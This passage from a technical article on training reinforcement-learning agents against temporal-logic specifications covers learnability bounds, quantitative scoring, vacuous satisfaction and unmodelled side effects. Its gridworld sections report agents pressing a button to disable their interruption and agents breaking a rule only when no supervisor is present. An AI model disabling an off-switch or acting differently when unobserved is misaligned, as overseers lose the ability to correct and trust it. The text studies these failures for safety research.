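This is about 9.5% when p = 0.000001 and N = 100,000. In the other 90.5% of cases the algorithm has to guess, and no guess is good in both buildings. Choosing a button at random and sticking with it succeeds half the time in each. The algorithm therefore finds a good policy with probability at most 0.095 + 0.905/2, or about 55%, in at least one of the buildings.

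More data help only if p is not too small. To fail with probability at most δ in both buildings, the algorithm needs (1 − p)ᴺ/2 ≤ δ, which gives the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1 and p = 0.000001, this is about 1.6 million presses, and for p = 0.000000001 it is about 1.6 billion. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed N works for every building.

The same buildings rule out a guarantee for the safety task "never enter the storeroom". Yang and colleagues extend the proof to all other non-finitary formulas by showing that each has a trace ending in a loop, and that the verdict can still change after any number of repetitions. They give the lobby the labels from that loop, so that leaving through one exit satisfies the formula and leaving through the other violates it.

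A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has to reach the office within 60 steps, either button gets it there with probability at most 0.00006, so every policy is within 0.00006 of the best one. The guarantee is then easy to meet but of little use, because PAC learning only bounds how far a policy is from the best available, and here even the best policy fails almost every time.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the two-button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell. Alur and colleagues point out, however, that existing methods work well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. Still, the theorem means that a long training run does not by itself guarantee a near-optimal policy. In a 2026 audit of trained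 agents, some runs never learned a policy that satisfied the formula.

After training, an engineer can also use a model checker to compute the policy's satisfaction probability, as Shao does with PRISM. This is often the stronger evidence, but it requires a model of the environment with the transition probabilities that the learner did not have.

### What extra knowledge buys

Suppose the engineer knows that every possible transition has probability at least p. Then failing to see a transition is evidence that it is impossible, since the chance of missing a possible transition n times in a row is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below one in a thousand after 688 tries if p = 0.01, and after about 6.9 million if p = 0.000001. PAC algorithms for "eventually" formulas exist under this assumption, and others rely on a known bound on how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.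 The engineer cannot get such a bound from the data, because there may always be a rarer transition that hasn't been observed. It has to come from another source, such as a simulator's code.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, avoid the need for a known lower bound on the smallest transition probability by giving up the finite deadline for learning. At stage k, their algorithm guesses that this probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and sets both the tolerance and the failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. If the true minimum is 0.000001, the guess is correct from stage 20 onwards, and each stage from then on has a PAC guarantee. The algorithm considers only policies that choose one fixed action in each state. There are finitely many of these, so once the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best and next-best satisfaction probabilities, any policy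 within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages return a policy that isn't optimal.

The theorem assumes a finite MDP with known states, actions and goal states, and a simulator that can restart from the beginning. With probability 1, every policy after some stage is optimal, but the algorithm never learns which stage that is, so someone who stops training at stage 12 has no guarantee. The proved lower bound on the gap is tiny. For an environment with ten states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, it is about 10⁻⁵⁸, and the tolerance doesn't get that small until stage 193. In practice, policies on nine benchmarks stopped improving much earlier, at a median of stage 2. On one benchmark, the algorithm found a good policy long before it could show that the policy was good, because its upper and lower estimates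 of the success probability began to converge only around stage 16.

Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm converges to the best satisfaction probability for all LTL formulas. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, a 2024 algorithm based on long-run average reward does, but it guarantees only that the policies get closer and closer to the optimum. Palasamudram and colleagues expect their own stronger result to extend to general LTL tasks, because these can be reduced to reaching a goal in a product MDP.

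Some tasks combine two requirements that have to keep recurring. A robot might have to maximise the probability of serving a set of offices infinitely often, while also returning to its charger infinitely often with probability at least q. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, prove that about

1/p + B/ε²

samples for each pair of state and action are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the expected time before a policy settles into a part of the environment that it never leaves. The number p bounds from below the probabilities of possible transitions inside regions where the agent can choose to stay forever. With p = 0.001, B = 100 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 41,000.

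This result needs more assumptions than the previous one. The MDP must be finite, some policy must meet the charging requirement, and the engineer must know valid values of B and p. The algorithm must also be able to sample any action in any state directly, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a physical robot. If B and p are unknown, Wagner and colleagues guarantee only convergence in the limit. They also prove that the 1/p term is unavoidable, even without the charging requirement. For example, a robot can keep returning to a checkpoint forever if the door back to it opens with a tiny probability on each try, but not if the door never opens. Distinguishing these two cases takes about 1/p samples.

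The guarantee also concerns probabilities across runs. The learned policy may fall short of the threshold q by up to ε, and the best solution may be to choose at random between two policies at the start of each run. If q is 0.9 and charging interferes with serving the offices, then in one run out of ten the robot might never return to its charger.

Another option is to change the meaning of the formula. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a logic in which "eventually d" scores λⁿ if d first holds at step n, and "always dry" scores 1 − λⁿ if the first wet step is step n. A conjunction takes the lower of its two scores. Distant events hardly affect the score, so there is a PAC algorithm that doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. But the best policy for the discounted formula may violate the original one.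 Suppose λ = 0.99 and the robot can deliver the parcel at step 80 by crossing wet floor at step 75, or at step 120 by staying dry. The wet route scores min(0.45, 0.53) = 0.45 and the dry route scores min(0.30, 1) = 0.30. The best policy therefore takes the wet route, although only the dry route satisfies F d ∧ G ¬w.

### What satisfaction probability leaves out

Even a perfect learning algorithm maximises only the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose policy A satisfies the delivery formula in 99% of runs, and in the other 1% the robot skids across the wet floor into a person. Policy B satisfies it in 98% of runs, and in the other 2% one wheel gets damp. Policy A is better by the formula, but if we rate the harm of a collision at 10,000 and of a damp wheel at 1, the expected harm per run is 100 for A and 0.02 for B.

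The designer can add a proposition for collisions and require their probability to stay below some limit. This is better than treating both failures as the same event, but the designer has to choose a number, which is part of what the formula was meant to avoid. Learning to satisfy a small limit also takes many samples. For tasks that combine reaching a goal with a limit on the probability of ever entering a bad state, Wagner and colleagues' method needs about B/ε² samples per state-action pair. To enforce a limit of one collision in 10,000 runs, ε should be no larger than 0.0001. With B = 100, that means about ten billion samples for each pair.

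Satisfaction probability also does not distinguish between behaviors after an irreparable violation. Once the robot has touched wet floor, the probability is 0 whether it backs out, delivers the parcel or keeps driving through puddles, so training on the formula gives no reason to prefer any of these. The delivery reward machine ends the episode at the violation, so the learner gets no experience of what follows. A robot in a real building will keep running after the violation, with a policy that was not trained for that situation.

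Policies can also score the same before any violation has occurred. If every policy has at least a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into the puddle at each step, then every policy has probability 0 of satisfying G ¬w ("never get wet") over an infinite run, and a careful policy scores no better than one that drives straight into the puddle. Finite episodes distinguish the two, since a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of slipping at each step stays dry for 1,000 steps with probability 0.999.

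### Scoring by degree

One response is *quantitative semantics*, which replaces true and false with a score for how well a run satisfies a formula. Adalat and Belardinelli use a version of LTLf with scores between 0 and 1. The labelling function gives each proposition a degree of truth. "Not" turns a score v into 1 − v, "and" takes the minimum, "eventually" takes the maximum over the steps, and "always" takes the minimum over them. Their monitor stores these minima and maxima and gives a reward at every step.

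In their cart-pole task, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the label "balanced" is 1 when the pole is vertical and falls gradually to 0 as its angle reaches 0.209 radians. A Boolean label would be true over that whole range, so the learner would get no signal that the pole was beginning to tip. They compared the two kinds of monitor with handwritten rewards in twelve environments. The table shows six of the results, measured as average task completion during training.

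| Environment | Handwritten reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Cart-pole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid with holes) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Island Navigation (avoid the water) | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

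The gains from the quantitative monitor are large where progress has a natural measure and small in most of the grid worlds, where straight-line distances ignore obstacles. In Frozen Lake, the Boolean monitor did better. The success measure also favours graded labels in at least one case, because task completion in cart-pole is the average of the same two quantities that the quantitative monitor rewards. Still, the difference in Acrobot is too large to dismiss, and it shows how little an agent may learn from a formula that only becomes true at the end.

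*Signal temporal logic* (STL) applies the same idea to measured quantities such as distance and speed. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL's standard score, called *robustness*. The robustness of "distance to the puddle is greater than 0" is the distance itself, which is negative inside the puddle. "Always" again takes the minimum over the run, so a run that passes 30 cm from the puddle scores 0.3, and one that goes 20 cm into it scores −0.2. A run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative.

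Robustness therefore distinguishes a shallow violation from a deep one, but only in the units the designer chose to measure. The robot's distance into the puddle in centimetres doesn't show whether a person was standing there. Because the score for "always" depends only on the worst moment, a robot that has been 20 cm into the puddle can go back in any number of times, up to the same depth, without lowering its score.

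Scoring a conjunction means comparing unlike quantities, such as 0.3 metres of clearance and 5 seconds to spare, so rescaling one of them can change which policy is best. Scores between 0 and 1 avoid the units but don't clearly separate satisfied formulas from violated ones. For example, if p scores 0.5, "p and not p" also scores 0.5, although no ordinary trace can satisfy it.

Maximising expected robustness can make violations more common. Suppose one policy clears the puddle by 1 m in 90% of runs and goes 10 cm into it in the other 10%. Its expected robustness is 0.89. A second policy always clears the puddle by 20 cm, so its expected robustness is 0.2. Maximising expected robustness favours the first policy, even though it violates the formula in 10% of runs and the second never does. A designer who wants both a large margin and a high probability of satisfaction has to decide how to trade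 one against the other.

Another difficulty is that, midway through an episode, the final robustness is known only to within an interval. If the agent has stayed dry for ten steps and its smallest distance from water was 0.3 m, the final score of "always" can be at most 0.3 but could be far lower. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore use STL formulas over short time windows to trigger the transitions of a reward machine, and use formulas about whole episodes only for evaluation.

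Quantitative rewards could in principle also encourage the robot to behave well after a violation, but Adalat and Belardinelli deliberately rule this out for safety formulas. After the first violation, their monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run and blocks the rewards from all other formulas. They want to prevent a self-driving car that has run a red light from collecting enough reward to bring its total back above zero, but this also leaves the car with no incentive to stop at the next red light.

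## Clauses that are satisfied without being tested

A car that never meets a red light satisfies "always stop at a red light", however it would behave at one. Any conditional requirement is satisfied in the same way if its condition never arises. For example, G (r → F a), "every request eventually gets an answer", is true on a trace without requests, because r is false at every step and an implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. An office robot with a dead radio therefore satisfies the formula, since it never registers a request.

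A formula is *vacuously satisfied* when it holds but some part of it has no effect on whether it holds. The satisfaction probability doesn't reveal this. If a formula requires a robot to answer every request, but a request arrives in only one run in a thousand and the robot always ignores it, the robot still satisfies the formula with probability 0.999.

### The substitution test

Hardware verification engineers encountered this problem long before robots were trained on formulas. A model checker can produce a counterexample when a design violates a formula, but Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, point out that most tools produce no such evidence when the formula holds. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, quote the experience of Beer and colleagues, who gave the first formal treatment of vacuity in 1997. They found that typically 20% of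 specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, mention later studies in which verifiers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem.

The classical test replaces one part of the formula with a constant that makes the formula harder to satisfy, then checks whether the formula still holds. If it does, that part wasn't needed. The constant is "false" if the part is under an even number of negations and "true" if the number is odd. To apply the test to the request formula, we first rewrite the implication as an "or", which gives G (¬r ∨ F a).

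- a stands under no negation, so "false" replaces it. F false can never hold, which leaves G ¬r, "no request ever arrives".
- r stands under one negation, so "true" replaces it. This leaves G F a, "answers keep coming forever".

A system that satisfies G ¬r never received a request, so it never had to answer one. One that satisfies G F a might announce "done" every minute whether or not anyone has asked. The second check needs care with finite episodes, where G F a only means that a holds at the last step. A robot that answers ten real requests, the last of them on the final step, would wrongly fail this check.

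Replacing one occurrence at a time can also miss vacuity. G (p → p) is true of every trace, regardless of the value of p. But replacing the first p with "true" gives G p, replacing the second with "false" gives G ¬p, and a system in which p varies satisfies neither. Replacing both occurrences with the same new proposition x and checking whether the formula holds for every possible x detects the vacuity. Ball and Kupferman show that checking a set of test runs for vacuity takes polynomial time when occurrences are replaced one at a time, while the only known methods for replacing them together can take much longer.

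The test doesn't help with plain prohibitions. In the wet-floor rule G ¬w, w is under one negation, so the test replaces it with "true". No trace satisfies the resulting formula, G ¬true, so the test always finds that w mattered, even in a building with no water. To find out whether the robot had to do anything to stay dry, an engineer needs a different check, such as training a second robot without the rule and seeing whether it gets wet.

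A vacuous pass can come from the system or from the choice of tests. Ball and Kupferman call vacuity *strong* if part of the formula has no effect on the result in any run of the system, which means that something the designer expected cannot happen. Vacuity is *weak* if that part has no effect in the tested runs, and more tests may remove it. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a requirement that applies only if a speed exceeds 100 within the first 40 time units. Nothing is wrong with the formula, but any test run that doesn't exceed that speed in time passes it vacuously.

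Ball and Kupferman test monitors in a similar way, by deleting one transition and checking whether the test runs still pass. The delivery monitor has a transition from m0 straight to m2, for the case where p and d first appear together. Run A never uses it and would pass without it, so a log containing only runs like A leaves that case untested.

### Two successful routes across the ice

Lorenzo Bacchiani's *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, from September 2026, carries the substitution test over from hardware to trained agents. The main example is FrozenLake, a standard practice grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Two further squares carry the labels act and reset, and the formula is

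F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

The last clause requires a visit to reset after any visit to act. One route to the goal crosses act and later reset, while another never crosses act. Both take eight moves and avoid the holes, so they earn the same reward and satisfy the formula with probability 1.

Replacing reset with "false" turns the last clause into G ¬act. The route that avoids act still satisfies this stricter formula, so it satisfies the original clause whether or not it visits reset. The other route violates the stricter formula, because it satisfied the original clause only by visiting reset. We have therefore seen the second agent meet the requirement to visit reset, but we know only that the first agent avoided the square that triggers the requirement.

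A policy can produce both kinds of run, so Bacchiani defines the *conditional vacuity* of a part ψ of the formula φ as

V(π) = 1 − Pr[the run violates the strengthened formula, given that it satisfies φ]

Suppose a policy satisfies φ in 80% of runs, and in 20% of all runs it does so by visiting act and then reset. The reset clause mattered in a quarter of the successful runs, so V is 0.75. If a policy never satisfies the formula, V is undefined.

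The environment, rather than the policy, may be the cause of a high V. If a wall surrounds act, for example, no agent can reach it. The *environmental floor* is the lowest conditional vacuity that any policy can have while still reaching a chosen satisfaction probability. In a small environment, Bacchiani computes it exactly, either by trying every plan or by solving a series of linear programs. When a policy has V = 1, a floor of 1 means that no policy could have reached the chosen probability with a lower V, while a floor of 0 means that another policy could have reached it while testing the clause.

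*Matched-reference excess* compares a policy with others that perform about equally well. It is the policy's V minus the average V of all other trained policies whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of its own and whose task reward differs from its own by no more than 5% of the possible range. A positive excess means the policy tests the clause less often than these others do on average.

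Bacchiani trained FrozenLake agents in three ways. The first used only the task's own reward. The second used a *sparse acceptance reward*, given once at the end if the run satisfied the formula. The third added potential-based shaping for progress on the formula. Each method had 50 training runs with different random seeds, and all three produced policies with the same task reward.

| Training reward | Mean excess | 95% interval |
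|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Shaped acceptance | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

The floor was 0, so the map did not force any policy to avoid act. Because the grid is deterministic, a trained policy either always visits act (V = 0) or never does (V = 1). The reported averages are consistent with 44 of the 50 sparse-reward policies avoiding act, compared with 28 of 49 for task reward (one run never satisfied the formula) and 24 of 50 for shaped reward, for a total of 96 out of 149. With these counts, a policy that avoids act has an excess of 1 − 95/148, or about 0.36, and one that visits it has an excess of 0 − 96/148, or about −0.65. The average for the sparse reward is then (44 × 0.36 − 6 × 0.65)/50, or about 0.24.

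The reset clause went untested by 88% of the agents trained on the sparse reward, compared with 48% of those trained on the shaped one. Task reward and satisfaction probability alone showed no difference between the two groups. Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, a second learning algorithm, and other learning settings to check that the result did not depend on one configuration. But this is the only environment in which the audit found that the training method changed how often equally successful policies tested a clause. In OfficeWorld, where an agent can collect coffee and mail in either order, about half of the policies left each order unused, and the training method made no clear difference.

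### When the environment or the reward decides

In a version of the Taxi task, where the agent picks up and drops off a passenger, an agent that triggers a maintenance warning must then visit a certain location. All 15 policies, five for each training method, delivered the passenger within the 22 steps allowed and avoided the warning, so none of them tested the maintenance clause. Bacchiani classifies this as *invariance*, meaning that the environment rather than the training determines the clause's role. The criteria allow that label when all the learned policies agree, but 15 policies that avoid the warning don't prove that every successful policy must avoid it.

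The environment can also determine whether a clause is tested. In a water-tank task, a controller that opens or closes a valve must keep it in the new position for a minimum time. The water level makes switching necessary, so both formula-based rewards produced policies with V = 0. In OfficeWorld, the agent must not step on decorations, but it loses nothing by going around them. Agents trained on task reward alone avoided them too, so formula-based training can't be credited with satisfying the prohibition.

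In other tasks, some training methods did not reliably produce a policy that satisfied the formula, so vacuous satisfaction was a secondary concern. The table shows the number of successful training runs.

| Task | What counts as success | Task reward only | Sparse acceptance | Shaped acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield grid, 9×9 | satisfying policy learned | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
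| Shield grid, 15×9 | satisfying policy learned | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Whisky and Gold | satisfaction probability 1 | 27 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Safe Interruptibility | off-switch left working | 3 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

In the two Shield grids, the agent has to visit several colours while avoiding walls, as well as bombs in one grid and a moving enemy in the other. The agent succeeded within 3,000 training episodes with the shaped reward, but still failed after a million with the task reward and after two million with the sparse reward. A reader who saw only the failures might conclude that the specification was impossible to satisfy.

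The last two tasks come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments for testing safety problems. In Whisky and Gold, drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. The policy that maximizes the task reward avoids the whisky anyway, and longer training on that reward fixed the failures in the table.

In Safe Interruptibility, the reward and the formula really do conflict. The way to the goal passes through a cell that interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. A button disables the interruption, but pressing it makes the path longer. Bacchiani's formula is F goal ∧ G ¬button. Of the 50 agents trained on task reward alone, 47 pressed the button, while none of the agents trained on the formula did. The formula-trained agents satisfied it with probability 0.5, the highest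 any policy can reach, because an agent that doesn't press the button is interrupted in half of all episodes.

The button clause made the difference. Training on F goal alone would also have favoured pressing the button, because doing so raises the probability of reaching the goal from 0.5 to 1. The comparison with agents trained without the formula shows that there was an incentive to press the button and that agents without the rule pressed it. The substitution test cannot provide this evidence for a prohibition.

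### Why deleting a clause and retraining can mislead

Weakening a clause, training again and comparing the policies does not reliably show whether the clause influenced training. In FrozenLake, for example, replacing reset with "true" makes the last clause trivially true and leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Bacchiani proves that if the agents behave the same with and without the clause, it may still have influenced training, and that if they behave differently, it may not have.

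Let φ_strong and φ_weak be formulas such that every trace satisfying φ_strong also satisfies φ_weak. By the theorem, any policy that satisfies φ_strong with probability 1 is optimal for both formulas, under both the sparse acceptance reward and the shaped one.

If a sparse reward pays R for a satisfying run, the expected reward of a policy π is R · P(π), where P(π) is its probability of satisfying the formula used in training. The expected reward is therefore at most R. A policy that satisfies φ_strong with probability 1 also satisfies φ_weak with probability 1, so it earns the maximum R whichever formula is used in training.

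Over a whole run, potential-based shaping adds the final value of the potential Φ minus its initial value. In Bacchiani's version, the final potential has one value a if the run satisfied the formula and a lower value b if it did not, so its average is b + (a − b)P(π). The expected total is therefore

R · P(π) + b + (a − b)P(π) − E[Φ(start)] = (R + a − b) · P(π) + constant

The factor R + a − b is positive, so ranking policies by shaped reward is the same as ranking them by P(π). The policies that were optimal for the sparse reward are therefore also optimal for the shaped reward.

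Both FrozenLake routes satisfy the full formula with probability 1, so both are optimal with or without the reset clause, and an agent could learn either route in either experiment. If the two sets of agents behaved differently, that might only reflect how the algorithm chose between equally good policies, and similar behavior would not show that the clause was irrelevant to the reward. Such choices can vary a lot. The sparse and shaped rewards discussed earlier have exactly the same optimal policies, yet 88% of agents avoided act under one and 48% under the other.

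The theorem applies only when some policy satisfies the stronger formula with certainty. It doesn't cover Safe Interruptibility, where the best policy for F goal ∧ G ¬button succeeds half the time. Deleting G ¬button changes which policies are optimal there, because the best policy for F goal presses the button.

Weakening a formula can go wrong in other ways before any training starts. The weakened formula may be trivially true or false, or equivalent to the original in the given environment. It may also coincide with the result of weakening some other part, which Bacchiani calls a *collision*. An audit of 173 published specifications (149 formulas from a project called DeepLTL and 24 reward-machine tasks) examined 4,526 subformula occurrences. It flagged 3,482 for collisions and 1,297 because the whole formula depended on them, with some overlap. Only 631 (14%) passed.

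That percentage overstates the problem, because replacing nested parts of the same clause almost automatically gives identical results. In G ¬hole, replacing hole with "false", ¬hole with "true" or the whole clause with "true" always gives the same result. We could still learn something about the clause as a whole from an experiment on that formula, but we couldn't attribute an effect to one of its parts. However, in Bacchiani's own benchmarks, no automatically weakened formula passed all the checks.

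A different experiment did detect an influence on training. Bacchiani trained two groups of 50 FrozenLake agents, one with a formula that requires a visit to act and the other with a formula that forbids it. Neither formula implies the other, and both allow the same task reward. Every agent learned to satisfy its own formula. The distance between the two groups, measured by which states their policies visit, was 0.618, against a threshold of 0.026 for differences due to chance (p = 0.0005). This confirms that the measurement can detect a difference when the objectives conflict. This is an easy case, though, because agents with opposite instructions should behave differently. A single clause in an ordinary specification may have a much subtler effect.

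### What happens when the trigger occurs

These experiments come from a single author and use small, finite environments, where a computer can calculate every probability exactly. For neural-network agents or continuous environments, an engineer would have to estimate conditional vacuity from sample runs. If 1,000 successful runs contain no trigger, the probability of a trigger in such a run is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This bounds how often the policy meets the trigger in the environment where the engineer sampled the runs, but it doesn't show how the policy responds to the trigger.

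An agent that never encountered a clause's trigger in training could respond to it in any way. A learner that stores its estimates in a table, as Bacchiani's agents do, keeps the initial values for any situation it has never tried, so its action there is arbitrary. A neural network will extrapolate from other situations, well or badly. More runs in the same environment don't help if the policy keeps avoiding the trigger. The trigger may still occur in deployment, since a taxi can avoid a particular square on a map but can't prevent a part from wearing out.

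In Absent Supervisor, another of the environments by Leike and colleagues, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty of 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Bacchiani's formula requires the agent to reach the goal and to avoid the tile when the supervisor is absent. All 50 agents trained on task reward had a satisfaction probability of 0.5, which fits a policy of taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. A test consisting only of supervised episodes would give such an agent a perfect score, because the condition "the supervisor is absent" would never be true, even though the agent breaks the rule in every unsupervised episode.

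Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the trigger to occur, and choosing policies that exercise the clause or retraining towards them. The first recommendation is sound, but the second depends on the trigger. If the clause is "after any spill, mop the floor", a robot that never spills anything satisfies it vacuously, and it shouldn't be retrained to spill more. The engineer can instead start some test episodes with a puddle already on the floor and check whether the robot mops it. But if the clause is about requests, a robot that parks where no request can reach it is avoiding its job, and high vacuity is a reason to reject the policy.

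Software testers use a related safeguard. *Doc2Harness* (2026) evaluates language models on building harnesses, the programs through which a coding agent reads files and uses tools. One test checks that a harness refuses to follow a link to a file outside the agent's workspace. A harness would also pass if it refused all links or if its reading tool never delivered file content to the model. The benchmark therefore includes *positive controls*, which check, for example, that a link to a file inside the workspace still works. If a control fails, the benchmark counts the associated tests as failed, whatever their results. The method also works for prohibitions. Before crediting a delivery robot with keeping off the wet floor, a tester can check that the robot crosses the same stretch of corridor when the floor is dry.

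## Side effects and constraints the formula omits

Vacuity checks and positive controls test the clauses in a formula, so they can't reveal a requirement the designer never wrote down. Suppose a vase stands on the delivery robot's shortest path to the desk, and no atomic proposition describes it. The robot can smash the vase and still satisfy F d ∧ (¬d U p) ∧ G ¬w.

### Runs with the same labels get the same verdict

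No formula over p, d and w can rule this out. Satisfaction depends only on the trace L(ρ) that the labelling function L produces from a run ρ. So if L(ρ) = L(ρ′), then for every formula φ over these propositions,

ρ satisfies φ if and only if ρ′ satisfies φ.

The proof is by induction on the length of φ. A single proposition is true at a step if it belongs to the label set at that step, and the two runs have the same label sets. "Not", "and", "next" and "until" only combine the truth values of shorter formulas at various steps. If each shorter formula has the same truth value in both runs at each step, so does the longer one.

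The robot could drive nearly the same path in two runs, hitting the pedestal and knocking over the vase in one and missing by a centimetre in the other. Both runs produce the same labels, so every monitor, automaton and reward machine that reads only these labels treats the runs alike. The robot's camera may clearly show the broken vase, but the reward doesn't depend on the camera image.

Now give the robot, with the parcel already in its gripper, a choice between two routes. One takes 8 steps and breaks the vase, while the other takes 12 steps and goes around it. Both satisfy the formula. If completing the task earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.95 per step, the routes are worth

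0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66 and 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54,

so optimisation favours the damage. Discounting is only one way for this to happen. If each step carries a 0.1% chance of slipping onto wet floor, the short route satisfies the formula with probability 99.2% and the long one with probability 98.8%. A learner that maximises the satisfaction probability exactly will also break the vase.

The vase example comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They point out that an objective about one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to everything else, so an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task.

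The two routes have traces of different lengths, and a designer could use that difference by adding a clause such as "no delivery in the first 10 steps". But this clause would also slow the robot down on days when the vase is somewhere else. Without the "next" operator, a formula can't express a number of steps, so it can't distinguish the two routes.

The direct repair is to add a proposition vase_broken, a detector for it and the clause G ¬vase_broken. The short route then violates the formula and earns nothing, so the robot goes around the vase. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) studies requirements of this form and develops ways to recognise early that a violation has become unavoidable. Somebody still has to supply the condition. Suppose there is also a 10-step route that misses the vase but knocks over a lamp. It is worth 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so the robot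 now breaks the lamp. The designer can add G ¬lamp_broken, but the robot may then cause another side effect that no clause forbids. Amodei and colleagues write that there may be many different kinds of "vase", and that it may not be feasible to find and penalise them all.

What the formula omits matters more as an agent becomes more capable, because the agent finds more ways to satisfy the formula that have harmful side effects. A robot that never discovers the 8-step route leaves the vase alone. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that, under the conditions it sets out, almost any objective that judges an agent by outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophic outcomes, while random or simple behaviour is safe.

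### What kind of thing is missing

In the vase example, the vocabulary has no proposition about the vase. The designer needs a new label and a detector to produce it before adding a clause to the formula. Old logs don't help, because they contain no data about the vase. Some missing propositions are much harder to detect than a broken vase. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2022) describes unintended changes to what others know or believe. If the robot moves a colleague's keys to make room for the parcel, the keys are undamaged, but the colleague now has a false belief about where they are.

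In other cases the proposition exists but no clause uses it. The building might already have a label for "the fire door is blocked" because another robot's specification needs it. Adding the clause G ¬blocked is then enough, and an engineer can check it against old logs.

The most difficult omissions are requirements that are not properties of single traces. For example, if the robot drops the only key to the storeroom down a drain, the harm is losing the option to open the storeroom. A rule against such a loss needs a branching-time logic, as does the requirement that a reset always remains possible.

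A single trace doesn't show whether the robot made things worse than they would otherwise have been. Suppose the vase falls at step 5 in two runs with identical labels, including vase_broken. In the first run, it falls only because the robot hit the pedestal. In the second, a gust from an open window would have knocked it over anyway. The requirement "the robot leaves the vase no worse off than if it had stayed at its charger" is violated only in the first run. A designer could add the label "broken because of the robot", but computing it would require a model of the building to determine what would have happened without the robot.

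A designer may also leave out a bad outcome because they wrongly believe it is impossible, as Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) point out in *Expectation Alignment*. For example, an office manager may think the gap beside the vase is too narrow for the robot. If the 12-step route were the only one, as the manager believes, a reward for delivery would produce the right behaviour. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a reward *misspecified* if at least one optimal policy in the robot's real environment fails to do what the designer expects. A designer can therefore check a specification carefully against their own understanding of the task and still get it wrong. According to Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, practical limits make some incompleteness in a system's model inevitable.

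### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty in using logic to describe actions. The *frame problem* is how to state what an action does not change without listing every unchanged fact. If 200 facts describe a building and a robot has 50 actions, each of which changes two facts, a complete description needs 50 × 198 = 9,900 *frame axioms*, which are statements that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

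Software engineers have the same trouble when they specify a procedure by what must be true before and after it runs. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter show in *"And nothing else"* that such specifications become long and hard to change because they have no way to express that a procedure "changes nothing else". Borgida (1992) compares several proposed solutions in *The frame problem in object-oriented specifications*.

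Raymond Reiter's 1980 solution for logic was a default rule that a fact stays as it was unless there is reason to conclude that it changed. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the rule remained untested and suspect for years, until advances in logic programming and satisfiability solvers made it the basis of important applications.

Reiter's default lets a planner predict that the vase will survive the 12-step route without a separate axiom for every step. But a planner that correctly predicts that the 8-step route breaks the vase still has no reason to avoid that route. To prevent side effects, the designer needs a default about what *should* stay the same, and has to decide which changes are acceptable.

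### "Change nothing else" as a clause

The most literal remedy is to write that default into the formula. For every proposition x that the task doesn't concern, the designer adds G x if x is true at the start and G ¬x if it is false. With propositions for the door, the lights and the vase, this might give

G ¬door_open ∧ G lights_on ∧ G ¬vase_broken.

The clause covers every change to an existing proposition that the designer forgot to constrain, but not changes that no proposition describes. It can also easily be too strict. If the robot has to open the door to reach the desk, no run satisfies the whole formula. For a finite episode, the designer can relax the clause to G F ¬door_open, which then means only that the door is closed at the last step.

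The *baseline*, the state against which we measure change, is the initial state. That works badly if anything besides the robot can cause changes. If a colleague switches off the lights, G lights_on is false, so the robot has an incentive to guard the switch. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent penalized for distance from the initial state would resist every source of change, including other agents and the natural course of events.

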